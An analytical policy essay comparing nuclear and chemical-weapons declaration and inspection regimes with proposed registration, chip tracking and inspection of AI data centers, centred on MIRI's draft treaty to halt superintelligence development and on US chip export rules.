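In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted for stricter satellite export rules in 1998 now sees them as a warning. He recalls that foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and marketing them as such. He fears that data centers will likewise turn to Chinese chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Lost sales leave American firms with less to spend on research.

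The Huawei figures are weak evidence about buyers in Brazil or Thailand because they concern the Chinese market, where the US government wants to prevent sales of the best chips anyway. Satellite makers could also replace American components more easily than an AI company can replace the fastest chips. His argument is stronger for ordinary buyers in the five newly controlled countries, who have done nothing wrong but must now wait for a licence. A customer that moves its software to Huawei's chips may not return to American ones.

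Foreign governments object that the United States is regulating businesses on their territory. Under the 2024 program, American officials could inspect a foreign data center and read its customer list, but the operator had volunteered and its government had given assurances. The November rule applies without the operator's consent or its government's assurances. It can require an operator that has never dealt with an American company to get a license before renting computers to a customer it may legally serve where it does business. The United States replies that a country may attach conditions to its own technology and that buyers may choose another supplier. This argument is less persuasive for AI chips, because one company supplies most of the market.

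BIS also needs staff to review the applications. The 2024 program saved work by replacing many licences with one thorough review, but BIS abolished it in the same rule that required licences for five more countries. The exemption for American buyers removes some of this work, but a Malaysian cloud company with excellent security now has no general way to earn the same treatment, however much it is willing to disclose.

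Host governments could make the reviews easier by collecting the facts themselves. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Since BIS considers how well a country cooperates on enforcement, a reliable register might help Malaysian buyers get licences. Malaysia would also know which chips were on its territory without asking Washington.

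## Nuclear and chemical sites: declaring what exists and what is planned

Governments have declared sensitive sites to outside authorities for decades. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that these states do not divert uranium or plutonium from peaceful uses. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does similar work at chemical plants. People who want international rules for AI often use these two systems as models, and a draft AI treaty from 2025 copies several of their mechanisms.

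### What a state declares to the IAEA

The state must make the declarations, using information it collects from plant operators. Under the IAEA's model agreement for NPT members, the state first reports its nuclear material, and the agency uses this report to create a single inventory, which the agency keeps up to date. The inventory leaves out material still in mines and ore-processing plants. A state may also ask the agency to exempt small amounts, such as one kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium.

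The state also submits design information for each plant, including its purpose, capacity and location, the layout of important equipment, the path of nuclear material through the building, and the operator's method of accounting for that material. For an existing plant, the state provides this information while it negotiates the Subsidiary Arrangements, a detailed annex that both sides try to bring into force within 90 days of the main agreement. For a new plant, the annex sets the deadline. If the operator changes the plant in a way that affects inspections, the state must report the change early enough for the agency to adjust them.

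Inspectors compare the plant with its declared design, and the material in it with the operator's books. For each accounting area and period they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock.

A result well above the measurement error suggests that someone has removed material or kept false records. The agency can also carry out a special inspection when it considers a state's information inadequate, according to NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*.

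The IAEA keeps a register of nuclear plants and inspects them, but it has no general power to refuse one. Under its rules from the 1960s, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), it can ask a state to stop building or running a plant only if its Board of Governors explicitly decides to. Under the later model agreement, the Board can call for urgent action needed for verification, and can report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency cannot rule out diversion of nuclear material.

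Since 1997, states have also been able to accept an Additional Protocol, which helps the agency look for undeclared activities. According to an IAEA booklet, states that accept it describe all aspects of their nuclear fuel cycle and give inspectors wider access. Myanmar's atomic energy department uses a form to ask about uranium and thorium holdings, trade, waste and specialised equipment (DAE Myanmar, 2018). It also asks for a general plan for the next ten years, twice the period covered by the electricity forecast in Finland's bill.

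### From 180 days to the decision to build

Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements sets the deadline for declaring a new plant. The 1976 version normally required a state to declare the plant at least 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. A state could therefore build almost an entire enrichment plant, which concentrates the uranium isotope used in reactors and bombs, before declaring it.

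*Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* (Acton, 2009) explains that this left the agency too little time to prepare inspections. The agency modified the clause in the early 1990s. A state must now send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a plant or authorises construction, whichever comes first. It adds detail as the project moves through design, construction and commissioning.

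The modified code also made an undeclared construction site a violation. Under the old text, a satellite image of a half-built plant did not prove a violation, because the state could still declare the plant in time.

### Fordow

Iran accepted the modified code in February 2003, shortly after the discovery of its secret enrichment plant at Natanz. In March 2007 it announced it was returning to the 1976 version. On 21 September 2009 it told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant, at Fordow near Qom. Four days later the United States, Britain and France made the site public, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*.

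Inspectors went there in October. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) reports that they found a plant with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Pipes and electrical cabinets were in place, but there were no centrifuges. The plant matched the design information Iran had supplied by then, so the dispute was about dates.

| Date | Event |
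|---|---|
| 2002 to 2004 | Satellite images show construction at the site |
| February 2003 | Iran accepts the modified code |
| 2006 | Construction resumes, according to the images; other governments say design work began |
| March 2007 | Iran announces its return to the 1976 text |
| Second half of 2007 | Iran's own date for the start of the enrichment plant |
| September 2009 | Iran declares the plant |
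| 2011 | Planned start of operation |

Iran declared Fordow early if the 1976 text applied, because the deadline would have been in July 2010 even if uranium had been due there on 1 January 2011. If the modified text applied, the declaration was about two years late by Iran's own account.

Iran argued that it could drop the modified code because its parliament had never ratified it. Acton replied that the parliament had never ratified the original Subsidiary Arrangements either, and that Iran regularly agreed to other changes in them without a vote. The IAEA held that neither side could alter the arrangements alone. The IAEA's position is legally stronger because the safeguards agreement provides for changing the arrangements by agreement and has no procedure for suspending them.

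However, the date of a decision is much harder to prove than the arrival of uranium. Iran said it had chosen Fordow for a backup plant because of threats to bomb Natanz, and that the site had previously been a general contingency center. If so, the construction from 2002 to 2004 may have had nothing to do with enrichment. But if Iran decided on the plant in 2006, it broke a rule that it still accepted at the time. The agency asked to meet the designers and see the original drawings to establish when Iran made the decision. Finland's government avoided this kind of dispute by changing its trigger from the investment decision to the grid agreement.

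The modified code also let the agency ask about plants that a state had decided to build but not yet declared. In a resolution that the UN Security Council (2009) circulated, the Board called on Iran to confirm that it had not decided to build any other undeclared nuclear plant. Under the 1976 text, Iran could have answered that it did not yet have to disclose its plans.

### Iran's declarations today

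Iran later resumed applying the modified code but stopped on 23 February 2021, the same month it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes Iran as the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not apply the modified code. Iran has publicly announced new reactors, and a vice-president spoke of excavation for one of them, but the IAEA has received no early design information about them.

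On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined in later. Inspectors have never seen the plant. The agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats think it is in a tunnel complex. If inspectors cannot follow up a declaration, the agency knows little more than that the plant exists or once existed.

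In early June 2026 the agency inspected the Bushehr nuclear power plant, but it had no access to the rest of Iran's 22 declared facilities. During the next reporting period it had access to none of the 22, according to a joint statement by the United States, Britain, France and Germany (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council (The Express Tribune, 2026). On 19 November the same four governments again pressed Iran to readmit inspectors to the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026).

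Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran for the interruption confused cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from the state broadcaster Press TV. Iran had told the agency in February that normal inspections were incompatible with its security while threats of attack continued. The agency accepts that attacks on nuclear facilities seriously harm safeguards, but maintains that a state may not suspend its agreement under any circumstances.

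Before the bombing, the IAEA Board had already found Iran in breach over undeclared material and activities, which weakens Iran's case. Its worry about disclosure is still real, because attackers struck sites it had declared, though they may well have known the locations anyway. Any state asked to list its most important computing clusters could raise the same objection.

### Chemical plants, past and present

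The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers former weapons plants and working industry in separate parts of its verification annex, which is on the OPCW's website. A state that joins must declare, within 30 days, every chemical weapons production facility it has owned or possessed since the start of 1946, including those that closed long ago. It must then destroy each facility or get permission to convert it to peaceful use, even if the facility existed before the treaty.

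Declarations of past activities can stay incomplete for years. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. In March 2026, the Security Council heard that Syria might have to declare at least two sites that inspectors visited in 2025, according to Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). Fighting in the region had paused further visits.

For industry, the annex sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by their danger and their peaceful uses. The fourth row of the table covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals.

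| Type of site | Threshold for declaration | Report on the past year | Forecast for the coming year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as nerve agents and mustard gas | Any production, except up to 100 grams a year in some laboratories | Within 90 days of its end | At least 90 days before it starts |
| Schedule 2, mainly ingredients for weapons with limited industrial use | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Within 90 days | At least 60 days before |
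| Schedule 3, such as phosgene, which industry makes in bulk | 30 tonnes | Within 90 days | At least 60 days before |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Within 90 days | None |

A Schedule 2 site must be declared if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years or expects to in the next one, so a company cannot leave the register just by pausing production for a year. If a Schedule 2 or 3 plant adds an activity after the annual forecast, the state must declare the activity at least five days before it begins. The state must declare a new Schedule 1 facility at least 180 days before operations begin, the same interval as in the old nuclear code.

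The UK filed its report on 2024 activities on 18 March 2025, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act annual report 2025*. It filed its 2026 forecast for Schedule 1 facilities on 20 August 2025, about six weeks early. OPCW staff use notes such as *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) to track which filings have arrived, which makes it easier to notice when a government is late.

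Before the pandemic, the OPCW planned 241 industry inspections a year. For 2024 and 2025 it planned 200 a year, including 130 at plants in the table's last row. Several thousand industrial sites must be declared, so a typical plant in that row may wait well over a decade for a visit. Inspectors visit Schedule 1 and 2 sites more often because a false declaration there would matter more.

### Challenge inspections

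Routine inspectors visit only declared sites. If one member state suspects another of hiding something, it can request a challenge inspection anywhere on that state's territory, declared or not. The suspected state cannot refuse, and may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. The OPCW's Executive Council can block a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters majority and within 12 hours.

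The inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to the treaty through what the annex calls managed access. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and negotiate which rooms inspectors may enter. It must then make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is not hiding a violation.

No member requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. The threat of one may have deterred some violations, but nobody can measure how many. Governments may also have held back because a request could expose their intelligence sources, prompt a request against them, or clear a guilty state if inspectors arrived too late. The right to inspect undeclared sites is worth less if governments are reluctant to use it.

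### How well the comparison fits data centers

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge defends the nuclear comparison in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The paper proposes an international AI agency and a ban on selling advanced chips to countries whose rules the agency has not certified. Belfield points to the size and cost of the largest data centers, and to a supply chain more concentrated than the nuclear one. He writes that the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control each have 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

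Belfield accepts part of Kissinger and Allison's objection that inspectors cannot count ideas. He says his proposals would lose much of their appeal if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduced the need for huge data centers. The estimates in *The Closing Window* suggest that better algorithms are already doing so. A threshold for AI training could be out of date within a year or two, whereas a nuclear threshold can stand for decades because physics largely fixes how much uranium a bomb needs.

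Large data centers are probably easier to see than enrichment plants. Satellites recorded the construction at Fordow, but other governments had to supply the details that showed its purpose. According to Iran International, the agency is now asking about a deep site at Pickaxe Mountain, where images cannot reliably show the depth or the interior. A plant like Fordow also needs far less electricity than Hall A of the example campus. But the outside of a data center does not show whether the servers inside are for AI, so visibility helps more with finding the building than with classifying it.

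The number of sites is manageable if the threshold is high. At the OPCW's current pace of 200 industry inspections a year, inspectors would need two to seven years to visit all the data centers above 10 MW in Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimate. There are more such sites now, and a threshold of a few dozen chips would add thousands of smaller ones.

Private ownership has not been an obstacle to declarations. Companies run most of the chemical industry, and governments collect their data and pass it on. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires some private licensees to complete a *Design Information Questionnaire* for the IAEA. Colocation is more difficult because a landlord may not know what chips its tenants have, whereas a nuclear operator has to know how much uranium is in its building. An international agreement on computing would therefore have to require governments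 to collect information from chip owners as well as landlords.

Commercial secrecy is manageable as long as the authority only needs an inventory. The IAEA may demand only the minimum information it needs under its standard agreement, and it must be ready to examine especially sensitive designs on the state's premises. It can also draw an accounting boundary around a secret process step and measure the material going in and out. A data center inspector could similarly read a tenant's chip list on site and count the servers without taking a copy of the list.

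Secrecy is a bigger problem when the authority wants to know what the chips are doing. A chemical inspector can take a sample from a tank while the plant's computers are off. In a data center, the possible violation is on the computers, beside the model weights and customer data that the company most wants to protect, so the OPCW's managed access would hide what an AI inspector came to check. Belfield mentions a partial remedy in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that returns its solution late may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing about what it is computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists leaks of sensitive information among the risks of verification.

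Data centers also change faster than nuclear plants. Draft UK nuclear rules would require an operator that changes a plant's purpose or design capacity to declare this as soon as it decides, and to send the final design at least 200 days before work starts. If the tenant of Hall A replaced its H100s with newer chips, it could multiply its computing power within the same 60 MW. Waiting 200 days for every such upgrade would be a heavy burden when chip makers release new models about once a year. The chemical system requires an annual forecast and five days' notice of anything new, which suits data centers better.

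Operators in all three industries can use permitted equipment for forbidden purposes. Iran's Fordow plant was supposed to enrich uranium to 5 percent at most. Iran later used it to make highly enriched uranium, and at one point connected two groups of centrifuges in a way substantially different from what it had declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Report Chides Iran for Undeclared Change to Fordow Uranium Enrichment Set-up*. Inspectors can notice such changes from physical evidence, such as new pipework or particles on a wipe cloth, which can show how far a plant has enriched uranium.

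A cluster can switch from running a permitted model to training a forbidden one without any change to its hardware. Computing also has no equivalent of "material unaccounted for", the gap that missing uranium leaves in a plant's stock. Once chip time has been used, only logs or power readings may show how. A declaration of a data center's purpose is therefore weaker evidence than a declaration of an enrichment plant's purpose. But a declaration of the data center's chips is almost as easy to check as a nuclear inventory, because inspectors can count them.

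If Code 3.1 applied to Hall B, with the delivery of chips in place of the arrival of uranium, the old version would require a declaration about half a year before the first delivery, when the building would be nearly finished. The modified version would require one when the investors decided to build, possibly before they signed the grid agreement. Neither version would let an international agency refuse permission for the hall.

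## A draft treaty that would put every large cluster in a declared facility

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft treaty modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical systems. Every member state would have to put all but its smallest groups of AI chips in declared facilities, which are sites it has reported to an international body and opened to inspectors. The treaty would also limit how much computing anyone may use to train a model. Scher and colleagues wrote the draft and published a version in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026.

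The treaty is meant to stop everyone from building superintelligence, defined as an AI so far above human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to make such a system safe, because its behaviour emerges from automated training and engineers cannot correct it line by line. They report that many experts see about a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction, and consider even that unacceptable. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving the safety problems. Readers who think the risk is far lower will probably find the treaty too burdensome, but a treaty with more modest aims would need much of the same system for registering chips.

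Because nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce a superintelligence, the draft treaty treats any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits as an attempt to build one.

### The council and the technical body

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only when all its members agreed. The council would oversee the Coalition Technical Body, an agency that would register clusters, check how their owners use them and update the technical limits. Either government could veto the agency's decisions. In an emergency, the agency's director-general could immediately change a limit, such as the size at which a state must declare a cluster. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

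Other countries could join but would have little influence. They could recommend amendments, but only the council could propose and adopt them. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can react faster, and that no agreement would work without the two countries that lead in AI. They say the council could admit more members, and leave negotiators to decide which ones. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but might be unable to sign, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying its agreement with the United States and the IAEA, under which it accepts nuclear inspections.

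The vetoes weaken the draft's challenge inspections. The OPCW's council needs a three-quarters majority to block a request, whereas the draft's council would have to approve each one unanimously. The United States or China could therefore prevent an inspection of its own territory. Other members could not block inspections of their territory and would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. The authors expect American and Chinese intelligence services to keep watching each other independently. That surveillance may be enough to raise an alarm, but neither government would have a dependable way to get inspectors into the other's territory.

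### What counts as a covered cluster

The duty to declare applies to a "covered chip cluster". This is a set of AI chips with more computing speed than 16 H100s, or with more memory than 16 H100s, which is

16 × 80 gigabytes = 1,280 gigabytes.

A cluster counts if it exceeds either limit. Nine chips, each with twice the memory of an H100, would count even if each were slower than an H100. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at 16-bit precision, and the American threshold of 2023 was more than 6,000 times as high.

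Chips count together if they meet any one of three conditions:

- they are in the same place
- the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total
- their owner has networked them to work together

The American order counted machines as a cluster only if they shared a data center and had fast links between them. Under the draft, three servers with eight H100s each are a covered cluster if they are in the same building, even if they are not connected. Two such servers hold exactly 16 chips and are exempt. In a colocation building, three tenants with one server each could create a covered cluster that none of them owns. The draft does not settle which of them would have to report it.

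Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centers are slower, so people with home computers should not cross the limit by accident. Spreading work over many small sites weakens any size limit, which is partly why the draft also counts memory and restricts some research.

### Why the limit is sixteen chips

The draft has two main limits on training. Developers would need approval for a run above 10²² operations, and no one could carry out a run above 10²⁴ without a special exemption. The authors chose the size of a covered cluster to fit these limits. At full 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would reach the lower one in

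10²² ÷ (16 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

The upper limit is a hundred times higher, so the same chips would need two years to reach it. The authors assume that the owner uses 8-bit numbers and achieves half of peak speed, which gives the same result. They call these assumptions optimistic but realistic. The table also includes a case at 34 percent of 16-bit speed, the figure used for the example campus in earlier sections.

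| Operations in the run | Rule | 16 H100s at full speed | 16 H100s at 34 percent | Hall A at 34 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Approval needed above this | 7.3 days | 21 days | 12 minutes |
| 10²³ | Ban on further training of older models above this | 73 days | 7 months | 1.9 hours |
| 10²⁴ | Ban on training new models above this | 2 years | 6 years | 19 hours |

Someone with an undeclared group of 16 chips could train a small model without permission, but would need a very long time to break the main ban.

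Cost was also a factor in setting the limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few private individuals own that many. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to a well-funded university laboratory's cluster, so some academic groups would have to declare their machines. The authors doubt that governments could find much smaller groups of chips, but say the limit might have to fall to eight.

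Better algorithms would make even a limit of eight too high before long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms improve by a factor of three each year, which matches the slowest rate in *The Closing Window*. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years to give the same protection. At the fastest rate, it would have to fall below one chip within a year. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the source Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer design behind today's language models cut the computing needed by a factor of seven.

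The draft therefore also bans or controls research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Enforcing this may be harder than counting chips. The authors suggest that American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. If these measures failed, the register could list every cluster that had to be declared and still omit the computers that mattered.

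### From private halls to declared facilities

Article V of the draft would require a state, within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, to find all its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities where necessary, and send the Coalition Technical Body a register of them. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. The state would have to update it at least every 90 days.

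Unlike the European energy database, this register would record the number of chips, but it would not have to name the companies that own or use them. Governments would learn the owners' names anyway, because under the plan in the appendix, companies and individuals would first report their clusters to national authorities. On the example campus, the tenant would have to report the cluster.

A declared facility would have to be accessible to inspectors. One possible test in the draft is whether they can reach it within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. A state could not spread its chips over more sites than inspectors can monitor, and the technical body could tell it to concentrate them further. States should also try to keep AI chips apart from unrelated computers. The draft does not require this, because AI chips often share a building with ordinary servers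 and separating them might cost more than monitoring a mixed site.

Groups of chips too small to count as a large cluster could stay where they are. The treaty would bar their owners from combining them into a larger cluster or rotating them among sites to avoid monitoring, and it would require the state to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales.

Except in an emergency, any transfer of registered chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction, because otherwise an owner could declare chips faulty and repair them elsewhere.

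Companies could keep their chips, because the treaty would not nationalise anything. If officials moved the chips, companies could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments might offer to buy small clusters or subsidise electricity at the new site. The US government could also take chips by eminent domain, but the Constitution would require it to pay for them.

Scher and colleagues see concentrating chips as a substitute for built-in mechanisms that might one day let inspectors monitor chips remotely. They rely on estimates by Aarne and colleagues (2024) that mechanisms able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need to reach the chips in person. Scher and colleagues also count it as an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to disable if a state breaks the treaty.

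### Three timetables

An appendix describes how officials would carry out Article V, starting with the largest clusters.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Monitoring starts by | What happens to the chips |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | Normally stay, if the owner can secure the building |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | Not specified |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | Move to a secured facility |
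| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | Move to a secured facility |

It makes sense to start with the largest data centers because a few sites hold most of the world's AI chips, and their owners can reach the training limits fastest. A large data center could keep serving customers while workers installed cameras, tamper-proof equipment and better physical security. If the owner could not secure the building, the chips would have to move elsewhere. Moving small clusters would take longer, partly because someone might first have to build space for them.

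The last row conflicts with Article V, which gives states 120 days to find and move every covered cluster. In the appendix, officials are still tracking down the smallest ones almost two years later. The commentary on Article V suggests a third schedule, with 10 days for clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents and a further 30 days for those above 10,000. The authors say their numbers are guesses for negotiators to revise, but a state needs to know on day 121 whether an unregistered cluster of 50 chips violates the treaty.

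Monitoring the largest clusters on the first day requires preparation. The appendix assumes that governments already know where their clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents are, have trained staff and have places ready for relocated chips. The national registers in the earlier sections would be of limited help in identifying these clusters, because most of them record power rather than computing capacity.

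### New data centers

Article V has no procedure for approving the construction of a data center. A company in a member state could put up a building, connect it to the grid and install cooling without approval from the Coalition Technical Body. The state would not have to declare the project when it decided to build, whereas the IAEA's modified Code 3.1 requires such early declaration for nuclear plants. The state would have to declare the building only when it was about to hold a covered cluster, because these clusters are allowed only in declared facilities.

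The body would control the supply of chips instead. Under Article VI, it would track each new AI chip from factory to installation, and every sale would need its authorisation. It would normally approve sales within and between member states and refuse sales to anyone else. The council could also limit world production of AI chips each year to enough for replacing old ones and modestly expanding the total. A developer might therefore finish a data center but be able to buy few chips for it.

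These rules resemble American export controls, except that they would also apply to data centers in the United States, and China would have a veto. If the veto covers individual deliveries, as the wording suggests, China could block a shipment to Texas and the United States could block one to Inner Mongolia. Each would have a reason not to do so, since the other could retaliate. Smaller countries would have no equivalent power.

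Developers and lenders might prefer an earlier decision. Singapore tells a company before it builds whether it may have capacity. Under the draft, a company could spend years and billions of dollars on a hall before learning whether its chips would arrive. A notice at the time of the grid agreement, as in Finland's bill, would reduce that risk and give inspectors time to plan their equipment.

### Permission to train and permission to operate

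The owner of a registered cluster would still need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors before each training run above 10²² operations. The owner would have to submit all the training code and data and an estimate of the computing involved. The inspectors would visit the site and check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and either country's inspectors could refuse approval. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the model and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

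The ban above 10²⁴ operations would affect models that are already common. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models exceeded the limit. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ operations. The technical body could exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety tests and other uses that it considered harmless.

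Running a finished model would not require approval for each task, but the owner would still have to satisfy inspectors that the chips were not secretly being used for training. Article VII would let inspectors use cameras, measure power and network traffic, or repeat runs of declared work. Inspectors could also slow the connections between chips, because training with current methods needs much faster links than running a model does. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

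Under the draft, sites need only be registered, but chip deliveries and larger training runs need approval. The technical body can also shut down a declared cluster. For an existing data center, that power matters more than the absence of a building permit requirement, because a company could declare all its chips truthfully and still lose the use of them if inspectors lacked a reliable way to check its work. Military and intelligence sites would get less intrusive inspection methods, which commercial owners may well resent.

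### The example campus under the treaty

The campus falls under the treaty whichever measure of size applies. Hall A alone holds almost 2,700 times the number of chips that triggers the duty. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a university laboratory with three eight-chip servers.

| | Hall A (running) | Hall B (planned) | Laboratory with 24 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the register | By day 120 | By the time it holds more than 16 chips | By day 120 |
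| Monitoring starts | Day 1 | When chips arrive | By day 120 or in year 2, depending on the timetable |
| Location of the chips | May stay if secured | Each delivery needs approval | Move to a declared facility |
| Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | 19 hours | 6 hours | 4 years |

The AI company that rents Hall A could no longer train new models of the usual size there. It could keep selling access to its existing models, as long as foreign inspectors could confirm that it was doing only that. The operator would have to admit the inspectors and allow cameras in the computer room.

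Hall B would need no permission from the treaty's institutions until its chips were due. By then the tenant might no longer want it, since a 200 MW hall is worth much less to a company that isn't allowed to train large models. If the hall only served customers, it could be useful for years, but its investors would depend on the two governments continuing to agree.

The laboratory's machines would be moved to a distant building, though its researchers could still log in to them. This would disrupt the laboratory more than the company in Hall A, whose chips would stay in place, even though the laboratory would need at least four years to break the main ban with its own chips.

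### Licences, bans and smaller steps

ControlAI, a campaign group that also wants to prohibit superintelligence, has published a plan called *A Narrow Path*. It is meant to prevent extinction for at least 20 years by having countries coordinate a response instead of having a single power impose one. Under the plan, national regulators with adequate independence from politicians would uphold a licensing system. This would put fewer foreign officials in each data center than MIRI's draft, but countries would need to trust each other's regulators more. The American and Chinese governments would each have good reason to doubt that the other's regulator could refuse a project its leadership wanted.

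The group opposes a ban on new data centers in the United States, a simpler measure that some American campaigners support. Leahy and Alfour argue in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that companies would put the money into better algorithms or build abroad, while China carried on. They note that training a model equal to GPT-2, an early language model, once cost about $43,000 and now costs about $73, so companies could do more with the data centers they already have. They want international agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined. No country would then have to restrict itself alone, but nothing would happen until the most reluctant of the necessary countries agreed.

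Another proposal, Plan A, includes registration and inspection rules that a national government could impose by itself. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, chip factories, companies that buy chips and data centers would all register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips, and data centers would have to be very secure against cyberattack. The government would then know where the chips were.

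Scher and colleagues also describe smaller steps that might lead to their treaty. The United States and China would first track chips within their own borders. They would then exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems, including the hardware and the location and capacity of the data centers, and warn each other of major training runs. They would negotiate binding limits later. The exchange would be useful even if no treaty followed, because each government could compare the other's report with its own intelligence.

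In September 2026 the two countries announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The channel would fit the second stage, but it does not by itself require either country to list its data centers.

### Would governments agree to it?

The authors concede that neither government is worried enough to accept the treaty today. But they argue that leaders would act if they understood the danger, and that a text should be ready when they do. MIRI adds that political will often appears suddenly, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. This is a fair reason to write a draft, but it doesn't explain as well why a frightened government would choose this treaty. Fear of a rival's AI could also lead it to build faster and hide more.

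According to the proposal, waiting also carries risks. More chips would spread to more places, and states that do not yet have large secret AI facilities might build them. Developers might also train a model that is dangerous just to run. Inspectors would then have to judge what each model was doing, which is much harder than checking that no one is training a new one.

The treaty would hurt the countries and companies that now lead in AI. Its disadvantages, according to Scher and colleagues, include the loss of useful new AI, damage to industry and financial markets, and the end of the American lead. They accept these losses to avoid a greater one, but do not estimate how large they would be. Letting owners run existing models would preserve part of the industry's investment. Scher and colleagues also considered destroying all AI chips, which might force a country that broke the treaty to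 spend a decade or more rebuilding. They rejected this because they expect monitoring to work and want to keep the benefits of existing AI.

To leave the treaty, a country would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, send its covered clusters abroad or make them permanently unusable. A country with no seat on the council might hesitate to accept those terms, but if it stayed out, members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips.

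### Surveillance and concentrated power

A government that registers computers, reads training data and tracks researchers could misuse all three powers. Scher and colleagues admit this, but argue that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the world's most powerful technology. They think narrow legal powers, openness and control by several countries would limit abuse under the treaty.

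Their comparison is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is fairly likely without the treaty. Otherwise, the treaty would be sure to concentrate power in order to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen. It would also give two governments authority over AI everywhere, and their shared interest in keeping others out could outlast the danger. Other members could complain at a review conference every three years, but they could not change the treaty's text.

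The Astral Codex Ten article answers the surveillance objection by comparing chip rules with the regulation of everyday products such as eggs or milk. The comparison fits factories and data centers, where inspectors visit a business and check its equipment, but not MIRI's restrictions on research. Food inspectors do not interview scientists about unpublished ideas or track where they go to work next. A government could adopt the hardware rules without the research restrictions, but it would then have to keep lowering its limits as algorithms improved.

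Companies would also worry about their secrets. Inspectors could read training data on site, with a log of what they opened, but could not take away storage devices. The draft requires the Coalition Technical Body to protect confidential information, but also to pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. A Finnish company, for example, would depend on those two governments to keep its code from competitors, and both countries have large AI industries.

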